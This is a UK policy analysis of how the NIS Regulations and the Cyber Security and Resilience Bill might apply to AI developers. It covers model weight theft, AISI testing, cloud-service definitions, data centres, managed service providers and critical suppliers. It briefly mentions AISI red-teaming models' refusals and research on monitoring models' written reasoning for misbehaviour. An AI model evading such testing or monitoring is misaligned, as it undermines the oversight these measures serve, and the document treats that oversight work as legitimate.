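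Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December and due to last 36 months, the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but does not promise access before release. The government mainly agrees to work with the company on research, public services and security, and makes no financial commitment. The other party is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, rather than the British subsidiary.

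OpenAI's agreement is looser. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, the two sides will work together to understand the risks of AI, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed earlier, in February, continues an existing research partnership with AISI and lists the security of the AI supply chain as a subject to explore.

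None of the three agreements covers how the company guards its weights, screens its staff or reports a break-in. Their references to security concern the risks that AI systems pose or the country's cyber defences. They have no termination clauses, which would serve little purpose because a party can stop cooperating without breaking a legal obligation. AISI and Google DeepMind signed a separate research agreement in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists that agreement's first subjects as the monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and the effect of AI on the economy.

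### AISI's access to new models

Testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most substantial part of the voluntary system. Its staff try to get a model to help with dangerous tasks and look for ways around its refusals, then report what they find so that the developer can fix it. AISI has said that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this work. One stated aim, quoted in Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, was to help developers "strengthen the security of their systems". But passing these tests does not show that a model's weights are stored securely.

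AISI's access to new models can stop quickly, as autumn 2026 showed. Anthropic had let AISI test the Mythos preview in April, but in September it withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, and that one refusal might be an exception. The next launch would help show whether it was. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give AISI its new models, which made this Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

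The American government had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, which was at least part of the reason sharing was interrupted. It dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The companies were then free to resume sharing, but were not obliged to. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) considers the institute highly effective, but points out that it cannot compel anyone to share a model and depends on the laboratories' goodwill.

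### What the developers promise on their own account

The developers publish their own safety frameworks, which are more specific than the official guidance about protecting model weights. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all called for stronger security as models became more dangerous. The British Code does not scale security in this way. The companies revise their frameworks often, so the details may have changed since.

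The frameworks also state their limits more openly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it brought in a stricter security standard aimed at most would-be thieves, including criminal gangs, but did not claim that the standard would stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's framework drew its recommended levels from a five-step scale by RAND, an American research organisation. The blogger attacksurfaceai puts frontier developers in general at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation states. The blogger is an outsider and can see little of the companies' defences, but the estimate roughly matches Anthropic's own statement.

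Neither the official guidance nor the companies' promises, then, offer much assurance against the attackers that worry MI5 most.

### How well advice works

There is very little public evidence on whether companies follow any of this advice. The NCSC has reported that more than 500 organisations used the Secure Innovation guidance, according to London Loves Tech's *UK unveils package to shield start-ups from cyberthreats*. The figure does not identify AI developers, and "used" could mean anything from reading part of the guidance to making major security changes. DSIT found that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed its plan for a code and a standard, but they were consulted before the Code existed, so the result does not show whether companies follow it. There is no public register of companies that comply with the Code.

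Security advice works best for people who want to be secure but don't know how. A founder with ten employees may never have thought about who should be able to open the company's most valuable files, and a free booklet can change that. Frontier developers employ large security teams and already know most of what such advice covers. They lack the agencies' secret intelligence about who is trying to break in and how, so a private briefing from the NCSC or NPSA could be more useful to them than any published code.

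Even with better advice, developers would still have two reasons to underinvest in security. They have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights, but a company will rationally spend only enough to protect itself. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack British hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. Strict security also slows researchers down, and a laboratory that accepts the delay when its rivals do not may fall behind them.

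The arguments against going further are good reasons to keep any duty short, flexible and limited to a few large developers, but weaker reasons to have no duty. RAND, which studied seven American security compliance regimes to find lessons for AI, warns that overly stringent requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A detailed rule written in 2023 might also already be out of date. However, Google DeepMind is not a small firm, and "proportionate protections" would be just as flexible in a statute.

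### Why ministers cite the voluntary measures

DSIT presented the Code, published in January 2025, as one part of a larger plan. In its consultation response, DSIT promised "highly targeted legislation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems. No such law was in force by December 2026, and ministers have since pointed to the voluntary measures when asked about legislation.

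In February 2026, a member of the Lords asked how effective cyber security law was against AI threats and what the government would do to improve it. According to Westminster Brief, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for DSIT and listed existing general laws, a voluntary software code and the ETSI standard. In May, Lloyd said in *Cybersecurity* (2026) that companies developing digital technologies should follow international standards and the British codes, including the one on AI.

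These measures appeal to ministers because they already exist, cost little and need no parliamentary time. The government also avoids antagonising AI companies because it wants their investment and needs their consent to test their models. The ETSI standard is an achievement that Britain can present as leadership without regulating anyone.

In her February answer, Lloyd also said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill "does not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope". Organisations within its scope would have to manage the risks of the AI they use. A hospital whose staff rely on a language model would therefore have to secure its own use of the model, but Lloyd mentioned no matching duty on the company that holds the model's weights.

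## Whether model access is a cloud computing service

A law can apply to AI companies without naming them, so Baroness Lloyd's statement that the Bill does not "specifically" bring them into scope does not mean they are exempt. The NIS Regulations already cover cloud computing, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell remote use of models that run on large numbers of chips. If that is a cloud computing service, its provider already has a legal duty to keep it secure, whether or not a minister ever describes AI as infrastructure. Some of these products almost certainly qualify, while others are doubtful. Even if all of them qualified, many of a laboratory's research systems could fall outside the duty.

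### Who has duties under the NIS Regulations

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 were made to implement a European Union directive. They came into force on 10 May 2018, and the UK kept them after leaving the EU. They regulate operators of essential services and relevant digital service providers.

Operators of essential services work in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. A company becomes one automatically when it provides a listed service above a set threshold, such as supplying drinking water to 200,000 people. The sector's regulator can also designate a smaller company, but only for a service of a listed kind, and AI is not on the list. "Digital infrastructure" here means the basic systems the internet runs on, such as the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use.

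An AI developer is more likely to fall into the second group. As originally made, the *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* cover three kinds of digital service: online marketplaces, online search engines and cloud computing services. A provider needs neither a minimum number of users nor a designation to be covered. If it offers one of the three services and meets the size and location tests, it has three months to register with the regulator, now the Information Commission, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

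Operators of essential services and digital providers must both take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems behind their services. For operators, the aim is mainly continuity. Digital providers must achieve a level of security that suits the risks, and must prevent incidents or limit their effects, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains. "Proportionate" is as vague here as it is in the voluntary AI code, but a regulator can reject the company's reading of it and impose a fine of up to £17 million. However, the Information Commission has had a lighter role than the sector regulators. It was originally meant to act mainly after signs of trouble, rather than inspect digital providers routinely.

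The Regulations define security to include the confidentiality of data as well as its availability. A provider that lets an intruder copy model weights from its servers may therefore have breached its security duty, even if no customer noticed. Separate thresholds determine whether it must report the theft.

### Size and location

Small and micro firms are exempt. A 2003 EU recommendation defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A company generally has to include the staff and finances of the group that controls it, so a large American developer could not qualify for the exemption by selling through a small British subsidiary.

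A start-up with ten employees could be exempt even if it hosted a very capable model. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed an amendment to clause 7 of the Bill that would remove the exemption if the Information Commission or AISI determined that a provider's service posed a risk disproportionate to the provider's size. The 21 August edition of UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains that the amendment is aimed at services that would cause significant harm "if disrupted". The amendment's wording is broader and covers any disproportionate risk to national security, which could include the theft of a model.

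A provider falls within the regime if it offers its service in the UK and has its head office there. A provider with its head office abroad must nominate a representative in the UK whom the Information Commission and GCHQ can contact. The definition covers a foreign provider only once it has nominated a representative, so a provider that ignored this duty could try to argue that the other rules did not apply to it, though this would be a poor strategy for a company with hundreds of staff in London.

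Neither test depends on where the servers are. A server in Oregon that handles requests from British customers is part of a service provided in the UK, so uncertainty about where developers keep their weights matters less here than it did for CNI status.

### What the definition requires

Under the current Regulations, a cloud computing service is one that "enables access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Clause 7 of the Bill would replace this definition with one that keeps the idea of a shared pool and expressly includes on-demand access. MPs agreed amendment 13 to the clause in committee on 5 February 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026), so the version introduced in November 2025 is out of date.

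Access is on demand if the customer can start using the resources when it wants them, without negotiating each time. The company that enables access does not have to own the machines. Stevens & Bolton thinks a broker may count, depending on the circumstances. A website that passes its customers' requests to several developers' models is roughly that kind of broker.

A pool of computing resources is scalable and elastic if the provider can give a customer more of it as the customer's work grows, and take it back afterwards. Resources are shareable if many users share access to the service but the provider processes each user's work separately, even on the same equipment. These explanations originate in the EU directive, whose preamble also counts applications and services among "computing resources". This weakens any argument by AI developers that a model is not a resource.

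Cloud infrastructure services rent out machines and storage, platform services let customers build and run their own programs, and software services provide a finished application over the internet. SCL says all three count as cloud computing services, whether public or private. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, says the government stated that it would focus mainly on public cloud providers rather than on private systems for a single customer.

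The government thought that some software services, including most online games, entertainment and internet phone calls, would not count as cloud computing services, because the resources available to the user are not scalable. It must have meant the resources each user can draw on, since the provider's own servers can scale. A phone service adds machines when more people call, but each caller still gets only one call at a time.

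### Five products

The table applies the elements to five things that AI companies commonly sell. It treats on-demand access as a requirement for all of them, although the current definition only implies it.

| Product | On-demand access | Scalable and elastic pool | Shareable computing resources | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-token model interface | Yes, unless the release is restricted | Yes, up to the customer's limits | Yes, if a model counts as a resource | Probably a cloud service |
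| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, though jobs may queue | Yes | Yes | Cloud service |
| Consumer chatbot | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | Lawyers could differ |
| Agent that runs code in hosted machines | Yes | Yes, if the machines are more than incidental | Yes | Cloud service |
| Model sold through a general cloud platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cloud service, provided by the platform |

A pay-per-token interface lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. The provider charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an insurer has a model summarise 10,000 claims letters a day, then sends 500,000 in a day after a flood. The provider spreads the work over more chips and the bill rises fiftyfold, but the insurer doesn't sign a new contract. This is much more like renting computers than making a phone call. Developers cap the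 number of requests each customer can send per minute, but ordinary cloud companies set quotas too.

These systems also fit the word "shareable". A server keeps one copy of the weights in memory and uses it for many customers. To save time, it processes their requests in batches, so that a single pass over the weights advances dozens of answers at once. The server still keeps each customer's text apart and computes a different answer for each, which is almost certainly what the explanation means by separate processing, though a lawyer could argue that batched processing is not separate.

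The interface probably qualifies as a cloud computing service, although no British court appears to have decided the point in a reported case. The more serious objection is that the insurer is buying text rather than computing resources, since it can't choose the machines, install a program on them or see how many it is using. Customers of an online accounting package can't do those things either, yet software services count. If selling a finished output took a company outside the definition, very little would remain of the third category.

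That conclusion is weaker for a restricted release. When a developer offers a powerful model only to organisations it has picked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, nobody else can get access on demand. The chosen customers can still send requests whenever they like, so for them the service may well qualify as cloud computing. A model the developer has not released to anyone is not a service. The duty is therefore least certain for the models that a foreign intelligence agency would most like to steal.

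Hosted fine-tuning is easier to classify as a cloud computing service because it is effectively a platform service. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, and the provider uses them to train and store an altered version of the model. The customer is using the provider's chips for its own training job, which it can make bigger or smaller, and then running the altered model on the provider's machines.

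The case for treating model access as a cloud computing service is even stronger for agents that run code. The provider starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and the model uses it to write files, install software and run programs for the customer. A company that hires out the same machine without a model is an ordinary infrastructure provider, and adding the model can hardly take the machine out of the definition. The strength of the case does depend on how much the model uses the machine. If a chatbot only runs four lines of code to draw a graph, a lawyer could fairly argue that the customer has bought a graph rather than the use of a computer.

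Consumer chatbots are the hardest of the five to classify. A subscriber on a fixed monthly price gets a limited number of messages and cannot ask for a thousand conversations at once, so the service resembles the government's examples of games and phone calls. But many chatbots now store files, remember earlier work and carry out long tasks, so they have become less like phone calls since 2018. The same chatbot sold to a business may qualify when the consumer version does not, because the business can add 5,000 staff to its account in a morning. It would be odd for the provider's duty to depend on the price plan when both versions use the same weights on the same servers. In practice, a provider that secured those servers for its business customers would also protect its consumers.

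Free access makes little difference to whether a chatbot counts as a digital service. The service has to be one that companies normally provide for payment, but courts have accepted advertising as payment for this purpose, and most chatbots also have paid versions.

A model on a general cloud platform is clearly part of a cloud service, but it is harder to say who has the duty. When a British bank uses Claude through Amazon's platform, Amazon commonly runs the model on its own machines and charges the bank. Amazon is then the provider, and Anthropic is its supplier. Selling the model to Amazon would not in itself make Anthropic a provider of Amazon's cloud service, though a regulator might regulate Anthropic under the Bill's separate rules on critical suppliers.

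If this reading of the first, second and fourth products is right, the Regulations have applied since the developers began selling them, and OpenAI and Anthropic should have registered. The Regulations apply to any provider that meets their criteria, without a designation. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether it has registered. The Information Commission could remove most of the doubt by publishing its view on model interfaces, without waiting for the Bill.

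### Chatbots that search the web

An online search engine is the other category that might fit. The current definition covers a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a keyword, phrase or other input on any subject, and that returns links to the information. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training does not meet this definition, because it does not search websites or return links.

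Many chatbots can now search the web. The model turns the user's question into search terms, sends them to an index of the web, reads some of the pages and writes an answer with links to its sources. "Other input" is wide enough to cover a question in ordinary English, and the links satisfy the last part of the definition. The chatbot's provider could argue that the model performs the search rather than the user, that the links are only footnotes to the answer the user asked for, and that the real search engine is whichever company owns the index. The first argument is weak, since software does the searching in every search engine. The other two are stronger, particularly where the chatbot consults the web for only a small share of questions.

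European law has since adopted a definition that allows results "in any format". Under similar wording, a provider would have little room to argue that its links were footnotes rather than results.

The Competition and Markets Authority faced a similar problem under British competition law in October 2025, when it gave Google special status in general search, which lets the authority impose rules on the company. It included the AI answers within Google Search and left out the Gemini assistant, but promised to keep that exclusion under review. The authority was applying a different statute, and its decision does not bind the Information Commission, but it shows that a regulator can sensibly treat two products differently even when the same family of models powers both.

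Google Search is clearly a search engine, and its AI answers are part of it. A standalone chatbot with a search function could also fall into this category. If it does, and its model chooses the search terms and writes up the results, the provider relies on that model to provide the search service. The security duty would then cover the servers that hold the model's weights, even if the chatbot met no element of the cloud test.

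### The amendment on AI products

Kidron raised the problem in the Lords with her second amendment to clause 7, which would have added "an AI product or service" to the list of relevant digital services, straight after search engines. Peers call this a probing amendment, meaning its main purpose is to find out how the government interprets its bill.

The explanation published with the amendment changed within a week. On 21 August 2026, the question was whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by 26 August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had joined as a sponsor and the question had become whether the definition included generative AI models, including agents and language models. The new wording added the products with the strongest claim to be cloud services already, but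 dropped chatbots, for which a clear answer would have been most useful.

Both versions are about models, but the Regulations cover services. A language model is a set of files, which is not a cloud service, but selling remote use of it may be one. A minister could therefore accurately tell Kidron that language models are not in the definition, even though the companies that sell access to them could still have duties under it. Lloyd's statement in February has the same weakness, because it rules out a category made for AI companies but leaves the general categories unchanged.

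The Lords considered the Bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's official progress page, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Grand Committee does not hold votes, and an amendment passes there only if nobody objects, so much of its purpose is to probe the government. A minister's statement there cannot settle what the law means. A court will start with the words of the law, and may consult a minister's explanation of the bill if those words are ambiguous and the explanation is clear.

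Those words can be read broadly or narrowly. British courts often apply old statutes to technology that Parliament had not imagined if it fits the statute's purpose, which supports a broad reading. Travers Smith describes that purpose as catching providers that other businesses or people rely on for something critical to their operations. A hospital that depends on a model interface relies on its provider in this way. In support of a narrow reading, a minister told Parliament at second reading that "the scope of the NIS regulations is precise", and that the government regulated only where it had to, according to Westminster Brief. A company could use that to argue that a definition written for data storage and rented servers should not be extended to a new and very large industry.

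Kidron's amendment to the Bill would have ended this argument, but it did not define an AI product or service. On an ordinary reading, that phrase could include a spam filter or a talking toy. The exemption for small firms would have excluded some of these, but not a large shop's product recommendations. A better amendment would have named only remote access to general-purpose models.

Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed a different addition to the same list, "software or a digital platform", which would have included anyone who creates software for distribution. It might have covered a company that publishes its weights for others to download, which the cloud definition does not, because the company provides no continuing service once the customer has the files. This gap matters little for the theft of weights, because anyone can download them for free, but tampering with a popular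 model before its release could still do a lot of damage.

### Which Google company provides Gemini

The regime already covers Google, because Google Cloud is a cloud computing service, Google Search is a search engine, and both are far too big for the exemption. It does not necessarily cover Google DeepMind, because the Regulations put duties on the legal person that provides a service, and a corporate group is made up of many legal persons.

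Google DeepMind builds Gemini, and other parts of Google sell it. Google's terms have named Google LLC, the American company, as the provider for people in Britain who use its consumer services, and have generally named Google Cloud EMEA Limited, an Irish company, for cloud customers in the region. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, has reported in its accounts that its revenue comes from research and development for other companies in the group. On those facts, it is not selling a cloud service to the public, so its London head office does not bring it under the rules for cloud services, even though that office makes Google DeepMind look like the easiest developer for Britain to regulate. The companies that do provide Gemini have their head offices abroad and would come under the rules through a nominated representative.

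A lawyer for the regulator could try to argue that DeepMind, the British company, is a joint provider because it helps design and improve the models. But many firms help design a product without providing it to the customer, and the argument would be much stronger if DeepMind's own staff ran the servers.

A digital provider also has to secure only the systems it relies on to provide its service in the UK.

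| System | Within the provider's duty? |
|---|---|
| Servers that answer British customers' requests | Yes |
| Storage from which those servers load the weights | Yes |
| Tools that test an update and send it to the servers | Probably |
| A London researcher's account that can open the live copy | The provider must control its access |
| A research copy of the same weights on a separate system | Probably not |
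| An unreleased model and the machines that train it | Probably not |

The provider has a duty to manage risks to its servers wherever those risks come from, so Google would have to restrict, monitor or close the researcher's account. It would have to do the same for a contractor's account in Manila.

Google's duty as a provider under the Regulations does not extend to research copies of its models. Laboratories keep these copies for experiments, and the weights in them can be identical to those on the live servers. A thief could therefore steal the model by taking a research copy, even if Google had met all its obligations as a provider.

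One argument for a wider duty is that Google relies on DeepMind's research systems to provide Gemini, because it uses them to produce the next version. This is reasonably convincing for a system that sends regular updates to the live model, since an intruder there could plant a flaw that reached every customer. It is much less convincing for a training run that might lead to a product in six months, which Google relies on only in the loose sense that a car-hire firm relies on the factory that will build next year's cars.

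The provider and the developer are more closely linked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each sells its models directly under its own name, and although the contract may be with a subsidiary, neither group has a large separate cloud business between the laboratory and the customer. The difference between live and research systems also applies to them. An engineer at any of the three companies could move a model's weights from a system within the duty to one outside it by copying a file.

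## New categories in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the NIS Regulations to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and to suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. It would also let ministers add further activities without a new Act. An AI developer could fall into any of these categories, though mostly because of the harm an outage would cause rather than the harm from a stolen model.

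### Progress and timetable

The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, arguing that the 2018 Regulations were out of date. MPs held the second reading, the first main debate, on 6 January 2026 and examined the clauses in committee in February, but the parliamentary session ended before they had finished. The government reintroduced the Bill on 14 May, and MPs completed their remaining stages in a single day, 16 June, according to UK Parliament. On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment on AI cyber security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Lords gave the Bill a third reading on 2 November.

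Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Bill was still not law on 5 December and was due back in the Lords on 7 December. A bill normally returns at this point only if the Commons has rejected or changed a Lords amendment, so the two Houses had probably not yet agreed a final text.

The main thresholds and tests changed little before the autumn. They appear in the Bill as introduced, and government factsheets repeated the ones for data centres and suppliers in March 2026. Peers were still trying to amend the thresholds and tests in late August, and some details may have changed since.

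Most of the Bill's duties will not take effect when it becomes an Act at Royal Assent. Ministers must first make secondary legislation, meaning regulations that Parliament can reject but does not normally amend. Some of these regulations will bring the duties into force, and others will fill in details the Bill leaves open, such as the security measures a company must take. The government justifies this approach by saying that the detail is too technical for an Act, that it wants to consult industry first, and that regulators and companies need time to prepare.

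The official factsheets say the duties will take effect after Royal Assent, consultation and regulations, in that order, but give no dates. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons pointed out that the implementation timetable already ran into 2029 before the July reshuffle. A developer that fits one of the new categories could therefore wait years to find out exactly what it must do.

### Data centres

Clause 4 would add data infrastructure to the sectors in the NIS Regulations. The operator of a British data centre with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt would automatically have duties. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, which a company owns or manages solely to provide IT for its own business. The rated load is the maximum power available to the computing equipment, so unused capacity counts towards the threshold.

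These thresholds are low by AI standards. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so eight racks exceed 1 megawatt and 77 exceed 10. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so any British site that hosted such a training run would be well over both thresholds. But a server that holds a complete copy of a finished model's weights can draw less power than a kettle, and a small server room could hold several copies while staying far below 1 megawatt.

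Ofcom would run the regime day to day, although the Bill formally makes it joint regulator with the Secretary of State. Operators would have three months to give Ofcom their names, addresses, directors and contact details. According to the UK government, Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, enter premises, order interim security measures and impose daily fines for a continuing breach.

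Whether a laboratory has these duties depends on how it gets its computing capacity:

| Arrangement in Britain | Operator of the data centre | Threshold | Does the laboratory have the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory owns a 40-megawatt site and uses it only for its own research | Laboratory | 10 MW | Yes |
| Laboratory owns a 6-megawatt site and uses it only for its own research | Laboratory | 10 MW | No |
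| Laboratory owns a 6-megawatt site that also runs models for customers | Laboratory | 1 or 10 MW | Uncertain |
| Laboratory puts its own servers in a landlord's 20-megawatt building | Landlord | 1 MW | No, the landlord does |
| Laboratory rents computing from a cloud company with a 100-megawatt site | Cloud company | 1 MW | No, the cloud company does |

The uncertain case depends on what it means to provide IT "for that undertaking", the Bill's phrase for the owner's business. A laboratory could argue that selling access to models is its business and that the site serves nothing else. Ofcom could reply that the site provides IT services to thousands of paying customers, so it is not an enterprise data centre and the 1-megawatt threshold applies. Ofcom has the better argument, because the government's factsheet describes enterprise sites as ones that operate solely for the owner's own IT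 needs, and those needs do not include work done for customers, such as an insurer's claims letters.

A similar problem would arise inside Google if one Google company owned a British data centre and DeepMind Technologies Limited used it for research. The site would serve a different legal person from its owner, so its status as an enterprise site would depend on whether "undertaking" covers the whole group. This would rarely matter because large Google sites exceed both thresholds.

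OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so they would usually be in the last row of the table. The duties on their landlords or cloud companies would still give them some protection, but less than the term "data centre" suggests. The Bill defines the service as a physical structure with supporting infrastructure, such as electricity, cooling and security, so the operator must secure the systems that provide those things. The theft of a server would expose a failure by the operator, but someone who used a researcher's password to copy model weights over the internet might not touch any system that the building relies on.

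Data centre operators' duty to prevent incidents also remains focused on keeping the service running. But for digital providers such as cloud companies, clause 8 would replace the reference to continuity with a reference to the security of their systems. The amended duty on cloud companies would be much more useful against the theft of model weights than the new duty on data centres.

Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom bring a data centre of any size under the rules if an incident there would be likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would have considered in particular the site's customers and its connections to essential services, according to UK Parliament. This could have covered a small site that served several hospitals, but probably not a server room whose only importance was the model stored in it. The Bill appears to let Ofcom designate smaller operators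 individually under an existing power in the NIS Regulations, which would make part of the amendment unnecessary. Kanishka Narayan, then the minister, told MPs in February 2026 that a data centre below the threshold could instead be covered "in part" as a critical supplier if essential services depended on it, according to Hansard.

### Managed service providers

A managed service provider looks after another organisation's IT. Its staff may install updates, watch for intruders or reset passwords, and usually need powerful access to the customer's systems. An attacker who breaks into one provider may therefore be able to get into all of its customers' systems. In May 2024 attackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through such a company and put the personal data of around 270,000 people at risk, according to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025).

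Clause 9 covers providers that meet two main conditions. The provider must have a contract to supply a customer with "ongoing management of information technology systems", which can include support, monitoring or active administration. It must also provide the service by connecting to or otherwise accessing systems that the customer relies on. Small and micro firms are exempt, and a foreign company is covered if it provides the service in Britain.

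AI agents can now do much of this work. Suppose a developer signs a contract to run an accountancy firm's network, and its agent installs updates, investigates alerts and changes the firewall settings overnight. The developer would almost certainly be a managed service provider, because the contract is for ongoing management and the agent connects to the firm's systems from the developer's servers. The Bill refers to access by the provider ("P") or "a person acting on P's behalf". Even if an agent is not a person, the developer itself is connecting through its software, just as a conventional IT company does when an automatic tool installs updates.

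The answer is less clear if the developer sells the same agent as a general tool, and the accountancy firm's own IT manager gives it a password, tells it what to fix and checks the results. The agent still has access to the firm's systems, but the developer has agreed to supply an agent, not to manage a network. The government's factsheet excludes a company that sells software as a product, even if it sometimes sends updates remotely. But an agent that runs continuously on the developer's own servers is not much like software sold as a product, and the longer it works without instructions, the harder it is to argue that the customer is managing the network.

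| What the agent does | Who manages the customer's IT? | Is the developer a managed service provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a client's network under a contract with the developer | Developer | Almost certainly |
| Helps the client's own IT manager when asked | Client | Probably not |
| Works for an outsourcing company that runs the client's network | Outsourcing company | Probably not, though it supplies one |
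| Continuously configures and monitors a client's cloud account under contract | Developer | Yes, on the government's own examples |
| Writes one program and leaves no access behind | Nobody, after installation | No |

Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment that would have made these cases easier to separate. It excluded software support and help desks unless the provider had privileged access, meaning the ability to change a system's settings, install software on it or take administrative control. The definition would not have covered a chatbot that told an employee how to reset a password, but it might have covered an agent that could reset the password through an administrator's account, provided the developer also had a contract for ongoing management. This distinction is sensible for AI because it depends on what the agent can do to the customer's systems rather than how the developer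 markets it.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records an earlier debate among MPs on an amendment that would have limited how many customers one managed service provider could serve within a sector. A cap would be crude, since it could force a hospital to leave a secure provider for a worse one. But the concern about one provider serving many customers applies strongly to AI agents. A conventional IT company has to hire more staff as it gains customers, while a developer can give the same model administrative access to 10,000 networks within months.

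A managed service provider would have to register with the Information Commission within three months and protect the systems its service relies on. For an AI agent, those include the servers that run the model and the systems where the developer stores customers' passwords. The duty to protect them would therefore cover the copy of the model weights that runs the service, but probably not a research copy on a separate system.

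Managed services and cloud computing services have the same regulator and very similar security duties, but the Bill's definition of cloud computing excludes managed services, so a single service cannot be both. The new category matters most for an agent service that would not qualify as cloud computing, perhaps because the developer has built a separate system for each customer.

### The test for critical suppliers

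The government's main example of a critical supplier is Synnovis, which provides pathology services to the NHS. A cyber attack on it in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations in London, and the company estimated its losses at £32.7 million. The NIS Regulations imposed duties on the hospitals but not on Synnovis.

Clause 12 would let a regulator designate such a supplier if all of these conditions are met:

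1. It supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's essential or digital service, or similar services that other customers provide.
4. The disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.
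5. The supplier does not already have duties under the Regulations for the same service.

For the third condition, the regulator must consider whether the customer could get the goods or services elsewhere. For the fourth, it must consider the nature, scale and duration of the disruption. It must also consider whether the customer's own duties or another regulator could deal with the risk adequately. A speaker explaining the clause to MPs called the result "a very high bar indeed", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12*.

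### A hospital that depends on one model

Suppose a London hospital trust can no longer sort emergency calls without a developer's model. The Health Secretary regulates English hospital trusts under the NIS Regulations and would decide whether to designate the developer.

The first condition is that the developer supplies the trust directly. If the trust instead buys a call-sorting product from a software company that uses the developer's model, the software company is the direct supplier. The Health Secretary could designate that company but not the developer, even though an outage at the developer would stop the product working. This gap is significant because hospitals are likely to buy much of their AI as part of other companies' products.

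If the trust does buy directly, the developer meets the second condition because it relies on computer systems. An outage could delay ambulances or treatment, which satisfies the third condition unless the trust has a realistic alternative. A second model that the trust has already tested and can switch on in ten minutes would qualify, but a contract with a rival developer that takes three weeks to start would not, because emergency patients cannot wait that long.

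The fourth condition depends heavily on scale. An afternoon's outage at one trust might be tragic for a few patients without having a significant impact on daily life in London. If twenty trusts used the same model and lost it for a week, the disruption could easily resemble that caused by the Synnovis attack. The Health Secretary could also consider the developer's other regulated customers, including energy companies and cloud providers, so the developer of a widely used model would meet this condition more easily than the developer of a specialised one.

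Many direct suppliers would fail the fifth condition. If the trust uses an ordinary pay-per-token interface, the developer probably already counts as a cloud provider for that service, so the Information Commission would regulate it and the Health Secretary could not designate it for the same service. Designation is therefore most useful when a developer supplies a model in some other way.

A customer can also install the model on its own machines. An electricity network company might do this so that its control room does not depend on an internet connection. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would decide jointly whether to designate the developer. An outage at the developer would not stop the installed copy, so the case for designation would rest on the risk that someone tampered with an update before the developer sent it out. The electricity company would have its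 own duty to protect the installed copy if its essential service relied on it, but there might be no legal duty to protect the same weights on a research server.

Theft alone would rarely justify designation, because the third and fourth conditions both concern disruption and copying a model does not disrupt any service. A regulator could argue that a thief would study the copy to find ways of attacking the hospitals that use the same model. That risk is real, but the regulator would have to show that such a theft could cause disruption on a significant scale, which is much harder to show for a theft than for an outage.

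### Google DeepMind as a supplier to Google

A developer can also supply a cloud company, as Anthropic does when Amazon sells Claude to British customers. The Information Commission could then consider designating Anthropic, even if Anthropic has no contract with the hospitals and banks that use Claude through Amazon. This partly closes the gap for models built into other companies' products, but only where the intermediary is a regulated digital or managed service provider.

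The same argument could apply to DeepMind Technologies Limited, which does research for other Google companies. If one of those companies is the legal provider of Google Cloud or Google Search, DeepMind may directly supply a regulated company, and the clause does not exclude suppliers in the same group. This route would be the simplest way to give the British company its own duty.

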